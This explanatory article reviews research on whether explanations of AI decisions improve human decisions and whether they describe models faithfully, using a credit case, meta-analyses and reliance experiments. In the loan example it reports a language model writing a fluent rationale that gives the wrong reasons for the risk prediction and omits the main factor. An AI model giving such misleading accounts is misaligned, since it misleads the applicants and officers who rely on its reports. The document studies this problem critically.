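# Do explanations of AI decisions improve human decisions, and do they describe the model truthfully?

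## What is an explanation of a model's decision, and what is it supposed to do?

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems produce. It usually studies models, which are programs trained on data to turn an input, such as a loan application or a medical scan, into a prediction or an answer. An explanation is any statement or display offered as the reason a model gave a particular output. Researchers hope that explanations will help people decide more accurately and fairly, and that the reasons given will match what the model does, but an explanation can achieve either of these without the other.

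### One loan application

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications and examined one case. The applicant is 34, earns $92,000 a year, rents, has no default on file and wants to borrow $92,000 for a venture at 13.5% interest. The model estimated a 94% probability of default. The researchers treated anything above about 36% as a likely default, so a lender relying on the model would refuse the loan. What could the lender then show the applicant or the loan officer?

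The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a "feature", such as income or age) a score for its contribution to the output. In this case the amount requested scored +0.33, far more than anything else, and renting also raised the risk. The venture purpose (−0.07), income (−0.06) and age (−0.01) counted slightly in the applicant's favour. For an image, researchers lay the scores over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map. There are dozens of ways to compute the scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that every method rests on assumptions and that different methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction.

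The lender could instead offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. For the 34-year-old, the obvious change to suggest is a smaller loan. Ideally, a counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have altered the output, but Wachter and colleagues concede that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one, because some features are much harder to change than others.

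An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built on roughly 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. Its table shows the current applicant beside the five most similar earlier applicants for whom the model made the same prediction. In the paper's example, the model had predicted trouble for all five, but only four fell seriously behind on payments. A list of scores would not have shown the loan officer that the model was wrong about the fifth.

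The lender could also send a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng gave the leading scores to a small language model and had it write a rationale. The rationale was fluent, but it attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans, which is hard to reconcile with the scores above. In this case, one model described another model's prediction. When a language model explains its own answer in words, the result is called a self-explanation. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open language models predict loan repayment and also label each feature's influence as positive, negative or neutral. The labels matched computed attribution scores for between three and eight of twelve features, depending on the model and the wording of the request, while guessing would match about four.

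Finally, the lender could use a model that people can read. Chen and colleagues' model assigns points from a printed table. For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points on that feature. The model has 23 features in ten groups. It converts each group's points into a separate risk estimate and combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum. The tool also prints short rules. One covers 700 people in the data who had an external risk estimate of 63 or lower and were using at least 73% of their revolving credit; the model predicted a high risk for all of them.

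### Why a trained model needs explaining

An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the rules that a trained model follows. It starts with a flexible formula and adjusts the formula's many numbers until the outputs fit past examples whose outcomes are known. Pratama and Tseng's credit model consists of 1,650 decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no tests up to eight levels deep), a neural network (layers of weighted sums), and a smaller network that merges their results. Every part is stored on disk and can be inspected, but it is hard to follow how so many parts combine for one applicant. Wachter and colleagues note that a modern system can contain millions of interlinked variables, and large language models have billions.

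A model can be too large to understand even when its form is simple. A linear model is only a weighted sum, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that no user could follow one in which thousands of features matter, even if they could see every weight.

There are two ways around this. One is to use a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training is over. The scores for the 34-year-old and the written rationale are both post hoc. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that complex models need this kind of approximation, whereas "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The other way is to use an inherently interpretable model, such as the points table, which is simple or structured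 enough that a person can read how it reaches its output.

The boundary between inherently interpretable models and others is not firm. A decision tree, for example, becomes unreadable as it grows from six branches to six hundred. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, report doubts for this reason about whether inherently transparent models exist at all. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Researchers once gave that label to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more heavily than others, but later tests cast doubt on the label.

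Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a bank as an example. A loan officer checking a single recommendation wants to see similar applicants, a refused applicant wants to know a few factors to change before applying again, and an executive wants assurance that the model is reasonable in general. It is risky to assume that an explanation at one scope holds at the other. Across the 100 applications for which Pratama and Tseng computed detailed scores, income pushed the prediction in its more common direction only 53% of the time, so telling applicants that their income counted against them could be right for some and wrong for others.

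The post hoc approach is fairly recent. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Neural networks had no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained ones. In the 2010s, public concern about racial bias in sentencing and credit models raised the demand for transparency. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a program to develop models that their users could understand without much loss of performance. That year Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which varies the input around a single case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one mathematical form, and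 they used a rule from game theory to divide the credit among features. Both tools are now close to standard in credit risk, and the scores for the 34-year-old are an average of the LIME and SHAP scores.

### What explanations are supposed to do

The main claim made for explanations is that they make people's decisions more accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then check these reasons against knowledge about flu that the model lacks, and accept or reject the prediction depending on whether they make sense. The same argument supports a second claim, that explanations help people catch a model's errors.

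An accurate model might not be enough to improve people's decisions. Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases unaided, and in a retrospective study the system alone found more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did no better than those who did not, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The alerts came without reasons, and Amann and colleagues think this may have made dispatchers trust the system less. The system also raised a great many false alarms, which could explain the distrust just as well.

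Supporters also expect explanations to lead to fairer treatment, because an explanation might show that a credit model relies on sex or race, or on a feature that indirectly indicates either. Amann and colleagues list this as a benefit, but they also warn that a vendor could make a biased system look fair by selecting what its explanations show.

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would bring a different result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires disclosing the model's internal logic, which matters in jurisdictions that impose a legal duty to explain. In the credit model, past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs, although they feed into the loan grade, which ranked second. A refusal letter based on the scores could therefore describe the model accurately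 but leave out a past default that had lowered the applicant's grade.

Developers want explanations to help them find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which happened to appear almost exclusively in the atheism examples. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. Removing many such features and retraining lowered accuracy on the original test to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. A developer who compared the two versions only on the original test would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

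### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A developer looking for faults needs to know what the model relies on, while a doctor who only wants a hint about when to doubt the model might manage with less. This is one reason to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg say researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model behaves or computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst outcome may be an explanation that is convincing but false.

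Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Even an explanation that matches the model's behaviour may not match its computation. The rule about 700 borrowers agrees with the model's prediction in every case it covers, but the model does not use the rule in its calculations, so Chen and colleagues call it a summary.

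Whether an explanation helps anyone is a further matter, and all four combinations occur.

An explanation can be both faithful and helpful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. Snow was a spurious signal, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw the same photographs with the influential regions highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison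 group, so seeing the photographs a second time may explain part of the change, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments in which several thousand participants saw a model's predictions about apartments. Some could also see the workings of a simple, clear model, which is about as faithful as an explanation can be. Those participants were less likely to correct the model when it made a sizable mistake. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they reexamined their first two experiments, they found that the group shown the most information had the worst results.

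An unfaithful explanation can still improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so their decisions improve, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model works. The example is extreme, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

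The paragraph written for the 34-year-old looks both unfaithful and unhelpful. It presents age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, although, according to the scores, all three lowered it. Age was not among the four factors supplied to the language model. The paragraph also omits the amount requested, which was the largest factor by a wide margin. Pratama and Tseng note that one bad case from one small language model gives no failure rate, and they did not test the paragraph on borrowers. Still, if applicants believed the paragraph, they would worry about the venture and would not think of asking for less money.

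## Do people decide more accurately when the AI explains itself?

On average, people who see an AI's answer with an explanation decide only slightly more accurately than people who see the answer alone. They do much better than people who get no help, but most of that gain comes from the answer itself. Whether explanations seem to help in an experiment therefore depends heavily on which of these two groups is used for comparison.

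### The choice of comparison group

Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 60% of borrowers correctly and a model judges 85% correctly. If the officer starts following the model, accuracy will rise whether or not the predictions come with explanations. A researcher who compares officers who see explained predictions with officers who get no help will find a large gain but can't tell how much of it came from the explanations. To measure that, the comparison group needs prediction-only support, meaning the same predictions without the explanations.

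*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared three groups making two-choice predictions: people working unaided, people who saw the AI's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with short decision rules explaining them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the average scores, with 50 people in each group. When the task was to predict a person's income bracket, accuracy was 64% unaided, 70% with predictions and 73% with predictions and rules. Six points of that nine-point gain came from the predictions, and the other three could easily be chance. A study without the predictions-only group would have reported all nine as a gain from "explainable AI". When the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, the people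 who saw the rules did worst, with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 63.7% unaided and 63.9% with predictions alone.

A related weakness of many early studies is that the AI was more accurate alone than with a person involved. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this in all eight studies they reviewed in which explained AI had made people more accurate, on tasks from predicting house prices to spotting fake hotel reviews. In one of the hotel-review studies, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with explained AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is so far ahead, anything that persuades people to defer to it, even a false explanation, will raise their accuracy.

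### An experiment with evenly matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues then designed an experiment that made deferring to the AI less rewarding. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the test items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law-school questions. On the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct decision and a bonus only if they scored above 90%, so copying the AI would not earn them the bonus.

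The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, the estimated percent chance that the answer was right. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential. For the law-school questions, the researchers found no automatic method for producing reasonable explanations, so one researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. Some participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and others saw reasons for its top two answers. A third, "adaptive" version added reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. After screening, each group had about 100 people.

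The table gives average accuracy in percent. The figures for people are the ones that Schemmer and colleagues later compiled.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| AI alone | 84 | 84 | 65 |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
| The same, plus reasons for the top two answers | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
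| The same, plus adaptive reasons | 88 | 92 | 70 |

People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations changed the scores by at most a point and a half in either direction, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Better explanations did not help either. On the reviews, accuracy was about the same with adaptive highlights chosen by a person as with the automatic ones.

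These flat averages conceal a change in behaviour. Accuracy depends on the agreement rate, which is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right, and on the recovery rate, which is how often they reject a wrong answer and choose the right one. If the AI is right 84% of the time, then:

accuracy = 0.84 × agreement rate + 0.16 × recovery rate

A one-point rise in the agreement rate therefore cancels a five-point fall in the recovery rate. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI fail on easy cases learned to rely on it less.

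Participants found some explanations more helpful than the accuracy of their decisions justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-chosen adaptive highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who surveyed users instead of scoring their decisions would have concluded that the highlights improved accuracy.

The experiment led researchers to hold explanations to a higher standard, because it showed that improving on unaided people was too easy a test. But its own test was demanding, since a confidence score already gives people some idea of when to doubt the AI, which is one purpose of an explanation. The results therefore do not rule out that explanations help more than a prediction alone.

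### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. The most complete one on this question is Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Haag searched three databases, followed citations forwards and backwards, and included 27 articles reporting 33 studies.

Haag included only studies that tested feature attributions, similar examples or counterfactual explanations and showed them to participants while they were deciding. Each study needed a control group with either no help or AI help without explanations. Each participant had to be in only one group, because people who try several kinds of support learn as they go. Each decision had to be either right or wrong. Haag excluded studies in which people guessed what the model would predict, because predicting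 a model's output is different from deciding well. Haag also left out some studies because they did not report how widely scores varied and their authors did not answer requests for the figures.

Experiments differ in difficulty and scoring, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores. In the income task above, the rules added 3 points and the standard deviation was about 10.6 points, giving a standardised difference of 3 ÷ 10.6, or 0.28. Haag also applied a small correction, Hedges' g, which keeps effects from being overestimated in small studies.

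Haag averaged the results with a random-effects model, which lets the true effect of explanations vary from study to study and estimates its mean. Each result gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the variance due to the study's limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. Larger studies get more weight, but τ² limits how much more.

AI help with explanations had an average effect of 0.52 compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). Compared with AI help without explanations, the average effect was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants).

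These numbers are easier to interpret as the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other. If scores follow a normal distribution, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where d is the standardised difference and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The √2 is there because the gap between two people's scores varies more than a single score does. An effect of 0.09 gives 52.5%, where 50% would mean that explanations made no difference. Even the top of the interval, 0.16, gives only 54.5%. The effect of 0.52 against no help gives 64%.

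In a task where scores have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means roughly one more correct decision in every hundred, and an effect of 0.52 means about five more. The two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from the prediction, but it is clearly most of it.

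### How solid is the small gain?

The gain of 0.09 is only just statistically significant. When Haag removed the studies one at a time, the average stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, so the result does not depend on any one study. Study quality is a bigger concern. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials, which checks, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they might have reported results selectively. The 17 studies with a low risk had an average effect of 0.05 over AI help without explanations, and the interval included zero. The four with a high risk averaged 0.28. Without those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

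Four studies are too few to say reliably how much poor methods inflate results, and the pattern did not appear in the comparison with people who had no help. Still, the better studies are more credible when they disagree with the weaker ones, and their results leave open the possibility that explanations do not improve accuracy on average.

The earlier estimate by Schemmer and colleagues was almost the same, at 0.07, but much less certain. They had only nine articles and 11 comparisons with prediction-only support, so their interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. When they compared explained AI support with no help, the effect was 0.59. Their analysis and Haag's share several experiments, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The two analyses also treated confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as a kind of explanation, which kept Bansal's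 experiment out of their comparison with prediction-only support, while Haag counted them as part of ordinary AI help. Haag's choice could make explanations look less useful, because some control groups already had a hint about when to doubt the AI.

Explanations can still help or hurt in particular settings even though their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study of the same kind, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. In terms of the contest between two people, someone given an explanation could have anything from a 34% to a 70% chance of outscoring someone who saw only the prediction. One of the better results came from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. They scored 46.5% alone, 68% with predictions and 74%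 with explanations as well.

The kind of explanation does not seem to account for this variation. Haag found average effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect of feature attributions was distinguishable from zero, but the intervals overlap widely and a test found no significant difference among the three. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, which is a little stronger than the evidence allows. The interval for counterfactual explanations, from −0.26 to 0.21, is compatible with modest harm or modest benefit. The counterfactual category is also mixed, because it includes Alufaisan's decision rules, which state what keeps a prediction the same rather than what would change it.

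Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it contains information the person doesn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, people judged the sentiment of texts, and the explanations held almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected, so there was little to gain from them. Readers already know, for example, that "awful" signals a negative review. In the other, people tried to detect deceptive texts. Few people know which words indicate deception, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved participants' decisions.

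### Better than the best of the two?

Haag assumes that a person will make the final decision. An organisation that is free to choose could instead let the AI decide alone, or have people decide without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

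The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment that used the same design for both. The AI scored 73% on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

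Results were similar with and without explanations. The supplement to the study's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), reports a shortfall of 0.25 for the 142 effects with explanations and 0.21 for the 228 without. The gains over unaided people were also nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.65. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the averages could hide a real benefit. But the two analyses have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

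In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) used AI agents to find and screen experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots that write text, and to extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, gains over people alone were significantly larger in experiments where the AI explained itself than in those where it didn't.

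Explanations from generative AI could work better than the older kinds, but this comparison cannot establish that. Its baseline is people with no AI, so the gain includes the value of the AI's answer, and a system that explains its answers may also be more capable. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and warn that a feature associated with better performance may only reflect something else that the experiments with that feature have in common.

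An alternative to explained advice is to have people and the AI judge each case separately, then combine their judgments with a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the two approaches in 16 experimental conditions, covering about 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people, and reports that combining separate judgments was more accurate in 11. It did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely above chance and had little to contribute. For an organisation that mainly wants accuracy, keeping the judgments separate may work better than improving the explanations.

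### People, tasks and explanations outside the averages

Most of these experiments tested members of the public on tasks that need little training. In the nine articles that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, people identified dog breeds, rated online comments for toxicity and guessed professions from biographies. Higher-stakes tasks, such as predicting reoffending, also usually went to people who do not make such decisions for a living. The evidence is mixed for clinicians, who may have more knowledge to check an explanation against. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counts five studies in which explanations improved performance, six in which they had no effect and two in which they made it worse.

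Haag's averages cover only decisions that are right or wrong, so they don't apply to tasks like estimating a price or ranking candidates. They also leave out how long people took and what they learned. Learning may matter a good deal. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of Vaccaro's 2024 data, links explanations to better results when participants found out whether they had been right.

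The models and explanations tested are also mostly older types. Several of the pooled experiments used simple linear classifiers, and Bansal's used an early language model that could classify text but not explain its answers in words. Haag's selection rules allow scores, examples and counterfactuals, but exclude the free-form reasons that people now get from chatbots. These can include facts and arguments that a highlighted word cannot convey, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

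*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one experiment with written explanations, in which participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Those who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, about chance. Those who also saw explanations from a language model that the researchers had trained on data about how people decide were right 63.8% of the time. The wording mattered, because five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing but left their accuracy on AI-written texts at or below 50%. But the group that saw only the text had no AI help, not even a verdict, so the gain of almost 14 points does not measure how much the explanations would add for someone who already had the AI's verdict.

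## When do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes mainly when an answer is hard to find and the explanation makes that answer easy to check. In many experiments, explanations have made people follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong. This problem can be missed if only average accuracy is measured, because following the AI more often does little harm to the average as long as the AI is usually right.

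### Two ways to be right

The formula applied earlier to Bansal's experiment, which adds the correct answers that people accept to the wrong ones that they correct, holds for any task in which every decision is either right or wrong:

team accuracy = (AI accuracy × agreement rate) + (AI error rate × recovery rate)

An explanation that raises the agreement rate can also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes without lowering their average accuracy. The more accurate the AI is, the larger this loss can be. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a 15-point fall in the recovery rate cancels a 10-point rise in the agreement rate. If the AI is right 75% of the time, it takes a 30-point fall to cancel the same rise.

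The formula also gives the recovery rate a person needs to do better than the AI alone. If an AI is right 60% of the time and a person accepts 90% of its correct answers, rejecting the other 10% lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points. To do better than the AI, the person must correct more than 15% of its mistakes.

Avoiding overreliance is enough to recover from an AI's mistake only when there are two options, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With four or eight options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

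### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates on two kinds of task. In one experiment, 80 university science and engineering students each answered ten law-school logic questions with four options. The researchers chose the questions so that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. They randomly assigned 20 students to each of four kinds of support and paid everyone for correct answers. The expert explanations were those Bansal's team had used. The table gives the results in percent.

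| Support | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| The answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Students who saw the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, at 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). They were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only the AI's answer, a result that supporters of explanations hope for but few experiments have found. Accepting more correct answers accounted for about 16 points of the 24-point gain over that group, and correcting more wrong ones accounted for the other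 8. Even so, students who saw the explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The experiment was small, and each recovery rate is based on only 20 people who each saw four wrong answers. The strength of the evidence on recovery is also hard to judge because the paper gives the same test statistic for the differences in recovery as for the differences in accuracy, which is probably a copying error. A low baseline may explain part of the gain. Students who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its correct answers and scored 48.5%, whereas people in Bansal's experiment who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 69.5% on questions of the same type.

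On visual puzzles, by contrast, students did not do significantly better with a language model's explanation, a heatmap of influential regions, or a set of probabilities than with the AI's answer alone. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and 100 students, again in groups of 20, had to choose the missing panel from eight candidates. Students got 24.6% right when working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

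With the language model's explanations, students accepted 84.2% of correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones, so their accuracy was 57%. At that agreement rate, they needed to correct about 24% of the mistakes to match the AI's accuracy. The group that saw probabilities corrected the largest share of mistakes, 37.5%. The differences between groups in the share of mistakes corrected narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in 18. Groups of 20 are too small to settle whether the explanations made students worse at catching mistakes. The AI's answers also came from different models across the groups, and the researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each group, so some groups may have had more obvious mistakes to catch.

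In a smaller experiment with 27 students, an AI's explanations made the students more confident in their choices but no more accurate. Students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their choice each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

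Cohen and colleagues warn that their experiments cannot isolate why explanations helped on one task and not the other, because the tasks differed in the AI model, the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. Earlier work suggests two possible reasons.

### Can the person check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that take a very long time to find but little time to check.

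Explanations that describe a model's reasoning usually offer no such check. An AI might misread a negative film review as positive and highlight several phrases of real praise. The highlights look convincing, but they do not show that the review as a whole is positive. A model can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which may lead a person to reject the answer. Even when the answer is wrong, noticing the bad reason does not reveal the right answer. For some decisions, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer at the time.

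If Fok and Weld are right, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation describes the model truthfully. An explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still help, as long as it lets the person check the answer.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations allowed people to check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people who saw the AI's explanations beat both in only three, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, so the list shows that their theory fits past experiments, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

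*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some more direct evidence. In this experiment, people could consult both the AI's explanation and the evidence underlying its answer. People who used the explanations more also reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. The correlation for explanations was weak (0.26), and it is unclear what caused what. For example, people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

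### Is checking worth the effort?

Even if people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in five, and a check always lets the person correct the mistake. If each correct answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents per case. If it pays one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would make the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when checking with it takes much less effort than solving the task from scratch.

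The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. But when the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people followed the AI's mistakes about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they earned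 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned one cent.

These experiments are better evidence than a list of past results, because the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward. But they tested a very favourable case. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves so that anyone who followed the path could see every mistake, and few real explanations show a model's errors so clearly.

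### Applying both theories to the students' results

Neither theory easily accounts for the results on logic questions. Fok and Weld had classed the explanations in Bansal's law-school task as offering no way to check the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued that reading them took about as much effort as answering the question. Each theory explained why Bansal's explanations failed, but ChatGPT-5's explanations later succeeded on the same type of question.

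The content of the explanations may account for the difference. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, which let students compare the case for each answer. Fok and Weld had made a similar conjecture about the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expected that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. However, Bansal's participants gained nothing from seeing reasons for the AI's top two answers. An experiment could test this by having the same model write reasons for one option for some people and for all four options for others.

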